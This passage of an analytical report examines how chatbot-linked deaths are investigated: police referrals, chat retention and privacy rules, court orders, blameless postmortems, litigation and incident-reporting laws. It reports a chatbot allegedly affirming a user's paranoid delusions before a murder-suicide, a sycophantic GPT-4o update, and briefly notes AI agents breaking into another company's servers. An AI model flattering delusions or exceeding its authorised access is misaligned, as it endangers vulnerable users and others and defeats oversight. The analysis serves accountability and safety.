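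Human review reduces this number, but reviewers have a reason to err on the side of reporting. A missed attack can lead to lawsuits and a public apology, while a needless police visit usually stays private. That pressure must have grown after Tumbler Ridge. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that companies should be open about how they make these decisions instead of making more reports to the police.

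A police visit can be dangerous, particularly for someone who is delusional or suicidal. Officers may arrive armed, know little about the person and frighten them into resisting. Steven Adler mentions a distressed ChatGPT user who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, though the confrontation did not result from a referral by OpenAI. This danger is a good reason to treat suicidal users differently from people who threaten others, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it declined to report self-harm to the police.

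Escalation may also discourage people from confiding. Suppose that of every 1,000 people in danger, eight die if they confide in a chatbot and ten die if they tell no one. Suppose also that alerting a relative or friend lowers deaths among those who confide to seven per 1,000. If more than a third of the people who would have confided stay silent because they fear an alert, the alerts cause more deaths than they prevent. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT but not her therapist about her suicidal thoughts, might have accepted help from a friend it had alerted, or might have told ChatGPT nothing for fear of an alert.

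Some measures do not involve the police. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user may need support. People who choose the contact have less reason to feel betrayed, but the most isolated users may have nobody to name. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and to pause accounts where this keeps happening. Pausing an account warns nobody outside the company, and Van Rootselaar's second account shows how easily a user can get around such a barrier.

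OpenAI could test whether alerts discourage users from disclosing suicidal thoughts by introducing the alerts in some countries before others. If users in the first countries began to mention suicide less often than users elsewhere, but suicide rates in those countries did not fall, users there would most likely have stopped telling the chatbot about such thoughts.

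## Privacy limits on reading and keeping conversations

Companies promise users deletion and limited access to their conversations, which conflicts with an inquiry's need for complete records. An investigator trying to explain the sleepless driver's death would want four months of his messages, but the driver may have written them believing that he could delete them and that nobody at the company would read them.

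This conflict involves four separate questions: whether the company may keep the conversation, whether its staff may read it, whether the company may share it with a family, a court or a regulator, and who decides once the user is dead. Permission for one of the first three does not imply permission for the others. In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI promised that almost none of its staff would be able to open them.

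### How long companies keep conversations

The periods in this table come from the consumer policies that three companies had published by late 2025. Companies often revise these policies, so an investigator needs the version in force when the conversation took place.

| Service | Saved chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days |
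| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, with up to five years' storage for training if the user agrees | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Removed from the account, but copies already chosen for human review can stay for three years | Up to 72 hours |

Character.AI's policy gave no number of days. It let the company keep personal data for as long as its stated purposes required.

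The exceptions affect what an investigator can find. OpenAI can keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic can keep messages for two years if they are flagged for breaking its rules, and can keep their classifier scores for seven, so an investigator in the fourth year might find a high score but not the message that produced it.

OpenAI says it never stores prompts or answers for some business customers, under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. If someone comes to harm while using an app made by one of these customers, the app's maker may have the only transcript.

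Thirty days can easily pass before a family contacts the company about a death. If the driver deletes an embarrassing chat three days before the crash and his family contacts the company six weeks after it, the chat will be gone, although a note that the memory feature saved from it may remain.

If the company kept everyone's deleted chats for a year, few of them would ever help an inquiry. A service with 900 million users that opened 500 such inquiries a year would hold the deleted chats of 1.8 million people for each inquiry. Keeping only flagged conversations longer, as Anthropic does, is far less intrusive, but it would not have saved the driver's deleted chat because the classifier rated the danger in what he wrote as low. Acting quickly would help more, for instance by letting a relative or coroner report a death through a form that suspends deletion the same day.

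### The orders in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times later argued that users who had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles might delete the evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). VentureBeat reported that the order also covered temporary chats, and that some users were angry to learn OpenAI was no longer deleting their conversations. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with Zero Data Retention.

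The order also happened to preserve possible evidence about deaths. Chats that users deleted that summer should have survived. But if Adam Raine had deleted a chat on 11 April, the day he died, OpenAI would have been due to remove it by 11 May, two days before the order took effect on 13 May.

OpenAI stored these conversations separately, allowed only a small, audited legal and security team to access them, and said it would use them only to meet legal obligations. Its investigators therefore could not open them freely, and a voluntary inquiry into a death would probably not have been a permitted use.

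Wang lifted the general duty to preserve new data on 9 October 2025. According to Willison (2025), logs that OpenAI had already saved would still remain accessible, and the company still had to keep data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged.

OpenAI and the newspaper also disputed which chats the company had to hand over. The newspaper wanted a sample of 20 million conversations and, according to OpenAI, had earlier demanded 1.4 billion. The company objected that this would expose highly personal conversations of people unconnected to the case. It proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

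OpenAI's privacy objection had some merit. The company later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that rate held for the sample, the newspaper's lawyers would have received about 10,000 such messages in a copyright case, even if each conversation contained only one message. But the court had limited who could see the sample, and a company that selects the evidence itself can leave out material that hurts its case.

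The newspaper and other publishers have since alleged that OpenAI deleted chat logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search them. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A bereaved family would have even less chance than a large newspaper of finding out whether a company had kept everything.

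### Project Lily and the removal of names

Companies often protect users by hiding their names from the people who read their chats. Cox reported in September 2026 that hundreds of contractors in Project Lily rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that some of the material includes whole conversations. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

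Hiding the username does little to protect people's privacy if they type their names into the chat. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots saw users' real names and other private information. A conversation can also identify someone without containing any names. For example, if a man wrote that he had not slept for two nights and was about to drive until morning to meet an investor, and he then crashed, anyone who read the conversation might recognise him from a news report.

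Software can remove more than usernames. OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that masks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected version of a standard benchmark, it found 98% of the personal information. Suppose that a long transcript contains 200 identifying details and the filter misses each with a probability of 2%. It will miss four on average, and the chance that it catches them all is:

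0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymization tool and can miss uncommon identifiers. The filter has no separate category for employers, rare illnesses or unusual family histories, any of which can identify a person.

Masking can also destroy evidence. In OpenAI's example, an email from one person to another, the filter replaces both names with the same placeholder. If a user had discussed their mother and a friend, an investigator might not be able to tell who was who. Without dates, the investigator could not tell whether the chatbot's tone changed before or after the user stopped sleeping. A better method for an inquiry is to give each person a consistent false name and replace dates with day numbers, while a separate team keeps the key.

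Removing names is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not make a conversation anonymous. It also does not answer users who object to any stranger reading their chats. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably would not imagine a contractor analysing what they had typed. That same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about strangers reading their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

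Users get some benefit from this loss of privacy. Internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, which could make dangerous replies less common. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. A complete ban on human reading would make faults like sycophancy harder to correct.

Hiding names can also put users in danger, because a contractor who reads that someone intends to die that night can't tell anyone who that person is. The company could keep a restricted record linking each conversation to its account, which a safety team could open in an emergency.

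### Health information and other people's secrets

Conversations that precede a death often contain health information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless a listed exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or the need to defend a legal claim. A company's interest in improving its product is not one of these exceptions. When a European user survives an injury, asking for consent is usually the safest course.

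Comparing users who died with similar users who survived would be harder, because the study would need health data from many living people. The GDPR permits scientific research with such data only under safeguards and where EU or national law provides a basis for it.

The United States has no general equivalent. Its main medical privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It would cover what Sophie Rottenberg told her therapist, but generally not what she told ChatGPT. A 2023 Washington State law goes further and requires companies to get consent before collecting health data that isn't necessary for their service. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break their privacy promises.

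A person who confides in a chatbot may also describe a partner's drinking or a friend's diagnosis. These people never accepted the chatbot's terms, and most of them are still alive when the user dies. In Europe, the GDPR still protects their information after the user's death. American law usually gives them much less control over it, so an investigator in the United States should mask their details even when no statute requires it.

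The GDPR does not protect the dead. As veda.ng notes, its Recital 27 leaves the rules on their data to the member states. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, and then himself at the home they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and had posted videos of some of the conversations online.

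First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued that December in San Francisco. Its suit named OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

The bank alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's delusions that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the vents of his car. It also alleges that the chatbot told him that people were targeting him because of his divine powers, and that he had "awakened" it into consciousness.

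Fortune (2025) reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg's public conversations with ChatGPT do not include any about killing himself or his mother, Suzanne Adams. An investigator would most want to know what he wrote in his last days and how ChatGPT replied. In its lawsuit, the bank representing Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history. OpenAI's letters to the bank's lawyers would show what reason it gave.

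One possible reason is that the bank was asking for somebody else's conversations. It represents Adams, but the account belonged to her son, Soelberg, so the bank could not consent on his behalf. Soelberg's estate has a better claim to his records. The estate has also sued OpenAI, according to MLex's *Litigation over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son (US)*, so in this case the victim's side and the user's side both blame the chatbot. In other cases, the victim's relatives may want the conversations published while the user's relatives want them kept secret.

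In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI relied on Adam Raine's full chat history. The two positions can be consistent, because Adam's parents were suing over their own son's death and already had his transcript. But if OpenAI can use a dead user's full history in its own defence and withhold it from a victim's estate, it has a large advantage in deciding what the public learns. It would be fairer to set a rule for when these histories can be used or withheld before any dispute arises.

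OpenAI probably also still had everything Soelberg wrote that summer. He died while the copyright order was in force, so even chats he deleted in his last weeks should have been in the separate store.

The bank could not easily force a decision, because the Superior Court of California's February 2026 pause of the Raine case also covered the bank's suit.

### Who decides for a dead user

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law, restricts what providers of communication services may disclose to outsiders. It does not stop a company's own staff from reading messages, and it allows disclosure with consent. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to the disclosure of his email. The ruling allowed Yahoo to hand over the emails but did not require it to, according to veda.ng.

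Most states have also adopted a model law on access to a dead person's digital accounts. It gives priority to any choice the person made in the company's online tool, then to a will, and then to the terms of service. According to veda.ng, ChatGPT has no such tool, and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of what they write but give a widow no way to download it.

OpenAI could solve much of this with a setting that lets users choose whether, if they die, the company's investigators may study their conversations and whether someone they name may read them. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family, might have let investigators study her conversations but refused to let anyone she knew read them.

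The most important recent ruling concerns the chat logs of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, which OpenAI tried to keep sealed. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held back conversations with practical guidance on explosives or other weapons, but refused to remove potentially sexual content because ChatGPT's replies to a user who called herself a minor were a central issue.

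OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley answered that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body from the province had asserted a privacy interest. That is a reasonable test in a lawsuit, but it does little to protect a dead user whose relatives are also dead or do not know a court is considering the chats. Van Rootselaar had killed her mother and half-brother. In such cases, a court could appoint someone to speak for the dead user.

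Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it does not apply, companies will lose one reason for refusing requests from bereaved families, but living users will also lose the law's limits on what a company may volunteer to the police or sell to others.

Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. Its effect on investigations would depend on who held it. Doctor-patient privilege belongs to the patient, and after the patient's death a personal representative can usually waive it. If an AI privilege worked the same way, Soelberg's estate could release his chats even if OpenAI objected. If the company could invoke the privilege for itself, it could more easily hide its own mistakes.

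Privacy regulators can also seek disclosure. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting as part of an investigation. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Ways to limit what investigators see

A company can limit access to a case's files to a few approved people and log each time one of them opens a file. The log discourages staff from reading out of curiosity, provided that someone outside the team checks it. For the access limits, a company could follow OpenAI's example in its copyright case, where only a small team of lawyers and security staff could see the data. However, such a team may not recognise mania in a transcript, so an inquiry into a death also needs a clinician and an engineer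 who knows the model.

Asking the family's permission respects the people closest to the user, but it can distort the findings. Relatives who blame the chatbot are probably more likely to agree than those who feel ashamed or who mistreated the user. If a company studied only the cases where families agreed, it could overestimate how often its chatbot was at fault. Relatives may also learn things that the user kept from them. The company can ask for their permission without giving them the transcript, although some will reasonably insist on seeing what its investigators see.

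Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive records to investigators on request, because public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave those records out. The public would get a less detailed account and would have to trust the investigators, so the investigators' independence from the company matters.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, lets staff study patterns across conversations without reading individual ones. A language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a summary of each group that leaves out private details. The system discards groups with too few users. Clio identified the right topic about 94% of the time in a test on artificial conversations with known topics.

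Clio could help an investigator find out how common a danger is, but it would be a poor way to investigate one death. If 400 users a week elatedly described their plans after nights without sleep, and the system showed only groups of at least 1,000, it would either discard their conversations or merge them into a larger group about starting a business, where the driver would be indistinguishable from the other users. A lower minimum would reveal the pattern but make the people in it easier to identify. Even if the grouping were perfect, a summary would not show which week the replies changed or what the model had received before it wrote them.

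The company could instead use a system like Clio to find the group, then let a small cleared team read a random sample of its conversations with names replaced. If the team read 50 of the 400, 350 people's conversations would stay unread. If a fault affected at least one conversation in ten, the sample would have more than a 99% chance of including an example of it.

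## Blameless review, lawsuits and duties to report

Even investigators with every record need colleagues to explain their choices. In the sleepless driver's case, the log shows that the classifier checked only for self-harm, but not why. Suppose the engineer who built it had wanted to cover mania too, but had only two weeks and no labelled examples. If she fears for her job, she may write only that the classifier worked as designed, which is true. The company would then not learn about the deadline or the missing data, which may have left gaps in its other classifiers.

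### What makes a review blameless

Software companies developed the blameless postmortem to get fuller answers. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. A blameless postmortem identifies the causes without accusing any person or team. Its writers assume that everyone meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". Senior engineers then check the draft, including whether the root cause goes deep enough.

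Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Its usual triggers are technical, such as lost data or an outage, and most would not cover the driver's crash because the service kept running normally. A chatbot company would need its own trigger, such as any credible report that a user had died.

John Allspaw, who led technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described blameless review there in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who contributed to an accident give a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues that punishment starts a cycle in which engineers stop trusting managers and withhold details, managers know less about how people really work, and errors become more likely.

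Allspaw calls this a "just culture", but in medicine that term usually describes a stricter approach. David Marx's 2001 primer separates human error from negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations, according to *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* (2017) from PSNet, an American patient safety website. After writing the primer, Marx described three classes of behaviour in an interview with PSNet. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour means taking shortcuts that add danger. Reckless behaviour means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and a just culture still punishes it.

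An engineer who mistypes a classifier's threshold has made an error, and one who skips a test because it has always passed has taken a shortcut. An engineer who knows that the classifier misses people in danger and launches it without telling anyone may have been reckless. A reviewer who assumes everyone had good intentions could overlook the recklessness. A just culture can deal with it, but only if someone judges whether each act was an error, a shortcut or recklessness, and staff will speak freely only if they trust that person.

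### Does blameless review work?

The argument for blameless review assumes that people disclose more when they do not expect punishment, that the errors of competent people reveal conditions that would lead others to make mistakes, and that correcting those conditions prevents repeats.

Hospitals provide some evidence that people disclose more when reviews are blame-free. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) cites a study of short, blame-free meetings held as soon as possible after something went wrong, which found that incident reporting rose by 52%. Prompt meetings may have encouraged reports for reasons other than the lack of blame, and more reports are not necessarily more candid ones. The paper also describes hospitals where staff feared losing their jobs over a root cause analysis, even though the method was supposed to look past individual blame, so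 a company cannot make its staff candid just by calling its reviews blameless.

An employer also cannot promise that others won't punish its staff. The bank that sued over Suzanne Adams's death named OpenAI employees as defendants. An engineer who fully trusts her manager may still say little because she expects a lawyer to read her words.

The premise that errors reveal the conditions that led to them is well supported for mistakes made under pressure. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. Instead of blaming the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form, the hospital analyzed the case and found 17 errors. The cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number, and a junior surgeon who suspected the mistake had said nothing because the procedure was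 at a delicate stage.

Many decisions at a chatbot company are less like that nurse's. A team may have the test results and spend weeks deciding whether to launch a model. Its choice may then reflect the company's priorities more than conditions that could have misled a careful person.

The evidence that reviews prevent repeats is weaker. American hospitals have had to do root cause analyses of their most serious incidents since 1997, and Behrhorst and colleagues report that at many hospitals these became a formality for keeping accreditation. TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?* quotes a Spanish review of 21 studies, which concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place. TapRooT sells its own system for root cause analysis, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but PSNet reaches a similar one. In the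 method's favour, PSNet cites a 2013 study of American veterans' hospitals, which found more adverse events at hospitals that did fewer than four analyses than at those that did more. That may be because well-run hospitals both do more analyses and harm fewer patients.

*Implementation of mental health service recommendations in England and Wales* (While et al., 2012) examined 12,881 suicides by mental health patients between 1997 and 2006. In services that adopted a written policy of reviewing each suicide with staff from several professions and sharing information with the family, the suicide rate fell from 11.59 to 10.48 per 10,000 patients a year, a drop of nearly 10%. Services without the policy saw no significant change.

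Many services introduced several other safety measures in the same years, including 24-hour crisis teams, which While and colleagues associated with an even larger fall. The fall after the review policy may therefore have had another cause. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only deaths that a coroner had ruled suicides. They suggest that staff may have learned from the reviews, or that the policy may be a marker of services that were better in other ways.

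A later study of 19,248 deaths in England, *Mental health service changes, organisational factors, and patient suicide in England* (2016), found that safety measures had more effect in organisations with frequent incident reporting and low staff turnover. This fits the idea that organisations learn more when people speak up. However, organisations with more incident reports also had higher suicide rates, perhaps because each death generates reports. Progress may also have stalled, since suicide rates among British psychiatric in-patients have not changed since 2016, according to *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm*.

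Blameless reviews are therefore worth using to find out what happened, but a chatbot company has little reason to assume they will reduce deaths.

### When leaders overrule their staff

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some experienced testers felt that something was off. The company's leaders reportedly overruled employees who wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. These were deliberate choices by people with authority, and a blameless review might excuse them rather than explain them.

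It can help explain them. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that accidents happen because people believe that an accident is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the intended result is well worth the risk, and not because they gamble and lose. The third belief fits the GPT-4o launch, since users seemed to like the new version and the testers' objection was vague.

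But explaining why the risk seemed worthwhile does not justify taking it. Hollnagel's description could also fit someone who gains from a decision while other people bear the risk. OpenAI stood to gain from a popular update, and the users most exposed to its flattery had no say in the launch.

The main reason for not blaming engineers also applies poorly to executives. Engineers keep quiet because managers can punish them, but nobody on an ordinary review team can punish a chief executive, who may even decide who sits on the team and what it publishes. A review that leaves out who approved a launch in order to be blameless protects executives, who need that protection least.

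A better review would record, by role and without assigning blame, who approved the launch, which results they saw, which objections reached them, and what evidence would have changed their minds. The company could then check Google's assumption that people did the right thing with the information they had. If the approvers never heard that staff were worried about sycophancy, the company should fix the way such warnings reach them. If they heard a clear warning of serious harm and went ahead anyway, the board should decide separately whether they were reckless. The public evidence about the GPT-4o launch does not establish recklessness, since OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing.

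### Two published postmortems

OpenAI published its postmortem on the GPT-4o update in May 2025. That September, Anthropic published one on three infrastructure faults that had worsened its Claude models' replies in August and early September. Neither postmortem blames any individual, but they differ a good deal in form.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | Training made the model too flattering | Errors in routing, server settings and a compiler |
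| Timeline | Dates of the launch and withdrawal | Start and end dates for each fault |
| Scale | No figures for harmful replies or users affected | Share of requests affected by the routing error |
| Evidence for the causes | An initial assessment, with no test results | A technical account of each fault, with some of the code |
| Disagreement among staff | Testers' unease, which the company overruled | None described |

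The routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

The account of the compiler fault is a good example of blameless writing. Engineers had earlier added a workaround for a related problem, and they removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the root cause, which exposed a deeper bug. Readers learn what the engineers believed and why they were wrong, which is what Allspaw wanted from such accounts. Anthropic also acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the faults, and that its privacy rules had made them harder to trace by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations.

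OpenAI's postmortem is more candid than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI describes a contested decision and says it was wrong. Anthropic had no comparable decision to report. Being precise about a compiler is also much easier than being precise about a judgement that a jury may later examine. Neither postmortem concerned a death, and no major chatbot company appears to have published one that did.

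### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

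The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

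Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the policies and what the researchers shared. If the researchers knowingly broke a clear and reasonable rule, the company could discipline them under a just culture. If they did the work OpenAI had assigned them and misjudged an unclear boundary, dismissal would be the kind of punishment that makes colleagues keep quiet.

The dispute did not involve a user's death, but an outside investigator looking into one might also ask an engineer for sensitive information, such as classifier scores, drafts of a launch review or the reasons behind a threshold. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure how to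 avoid doing the same. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by telling staff exactly what they may share with an outside evaluator and by letting someone independent review the three cases.

### How lawsuits change what people write

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A good postmortem frankly lists what the company got wrong, so a plaintiff's lawyer would want it.

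*Attorney-client privilege* lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice from its lawyers. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, partly protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A company cannot make a transcript or an activity log privileged by sending it to a lawyer, but it may be able to withhold a lawyer's analysis of them.

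Companies therefore have a reason to put lawyers in charge of investigations, although this does not always protect the resulting reports from disclosure. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers direct an outside firm's investigation. A federal court still ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A chatbot company that routinely writes postmortems would have the same difficulty protecting them.

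Trying to keep a report privileged can also make it less useful. In a 2023 study of data breach investigations, based on more than 60 interviews, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limited who inside the company could read the findings. If a company investigated a chatbot death this way, it might get a good legal defence, but the findings might never reach the engineers who train the next model.

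Orders and duties to preserve evidence may also lead staff to talk by phone instead of writing things down. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to keep relevant documents, including drafts and internal messages, so an engineer's first guess that "we caused this" may stay in the record long after a replay has disproved it. Google's handbook encourages staff to share postmortems widely, but in 2023 a federal judge in California found that the company had failed to preserve employees' chat messages in an antitrust case.

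OpenAI must expect litigation over almost any death it investigates. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The organisation expects the suits to join the coordinated California cases, now called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If OpenAI wrote a review of how GPT-4o had answered one suicidal teenager, lawyers in that case and many of the others would want it.

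In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. California has a similar rule, but since a 1974 decision of the state's supreme court, the rule has not applied to strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. A company sued in California may therefore hesitate to write down that a change would have prevented a death.

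Keeping two documents is a sensible precaution. Engineers and clinicians would write a factual account with the timeline, model versions, scores and test results, assuming that a court will see it. Lawyers would write their advice about liability separately. The company would lose some secrecy, but its engineers could read and correct the account they need.

### The protection hospitals have

American hospitals can get stronger protection for their safety reviews under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an incident to an approved patient safety organisation, which collects them from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. The law does not protect the patient's medical record or other original records, so a family can still find out which drug a nurse gave and when.

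Congress passed a law to encourage hospitals to share their mistakes, and a similar law might help chatbot companies do the same. Under such a law, a company that found a memory feature was causing its model to flatter sleepless users could warn other companies without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

Critics object that families may never learn why someone died. A record can show that a nurse gave the wrong drug but not that managers had ignored three earlier warnings. In 2004 Florida voters gave patients a right to see hospitals' records of adverse incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal law did not override that right for records Florida requires hospitals to keep.

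Secrecy may also make the reviews worse. Behrhorst and colleagues describe traditional hospital reviews as a "black box" that left patients, families and frontline staff unsure how investigators reached their findings. Relatives often know things that are not in the records, as a psychological autopsy can show. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that relatives' accounts may complement those of professionals, but that hospitals vary widely in how much they involve relatives. According to the University of Manchester's *Improvements in NHS mental health care in England*, the 2016 English study's researchers said that mental health trusts where staff reviewed suicides with families had lower suicide rates. That is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that reviews work best in secret.

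Chatbot companies would also get the hospitals' protection without the duties that balance it. In the United States, a bereaved family can usually obtain a patient's medical record through the estate's representative, but no comparable rule guarantees them a chatbot's activity log. If lawmakers protect a company's analysis, they should first require the company to give the log to the family or an independent investigator.

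Aviation has a compromise that might suit chatbots better. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, so families can read what it considers the probable cause, but nobody may use the reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Both sides can still use its investigators' factual findings, and the court reaches its own conclusion from them. This requires an independent public investigator, which AI does not yet have.

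### What companies must report

A company that investigates a death privately may still have to report it to a public authority, depending mainly on where the death occurred.

| Law | What a company must report | Does it cover one user's death after a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including a death to which the model directly or indirectly led | Yes |
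| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk, which a general one usually does not |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches, loss of control | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Almost never |
| California's companion chatbot law, from July 2027 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | No, it asks only for totals |

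Only the European duty requires something like a root cause analysis. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which asked companies for "the chain of events" that led to the incident and for a root cause analysis describing the system's outputs and the factors behind them. The final version, from July 2025, keeps both requirements. A company that signs the code must send a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, even if it only has good reason to suspect a causal link.

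If the sleepless driver had died in France, his chatbot's provider would probably have to report the crash. The chain of events would include the saved note, the new model version and the reply with the route. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information it should be based on. A company could therefore submit one paragraph blaming "user misuse" and argue that it had complied, unless officials asked for more.

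The EU's reporting duty would not have covered the best-known deaths. Adam Raine died in California and Luca Walker in England, both before the rules began to apply in August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the lawsuits, in 2024 and retired it in 2026, so the duty may never have applied to it.

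The American laws are aimed at disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A single death can count if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, but a sycophantic reply to an ordinary user would hardly qualify. The companion chatbot law is more relevant because it requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to report a yearly total of referrals. But that total would have looked reassuring in the Raine case, where the chatbot had recommended help more than 100 times by OpenAI's count.

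*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged companies to report AI incidents. It adds that the EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. European officials might learn of several similar deaths without families, researchers or rival companies hearing about them.

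Companies' fear of lawsuits can also conflict with their duty to report. EU officials have to protect a company's confidential information, but an American court can still order the company to produce its own copy of the report. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. A European regulator that wants frank reports will have to ask precise questions, because companies have a strong reason to volunteer as little as possible.

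### Why public databases cannot fill the gap

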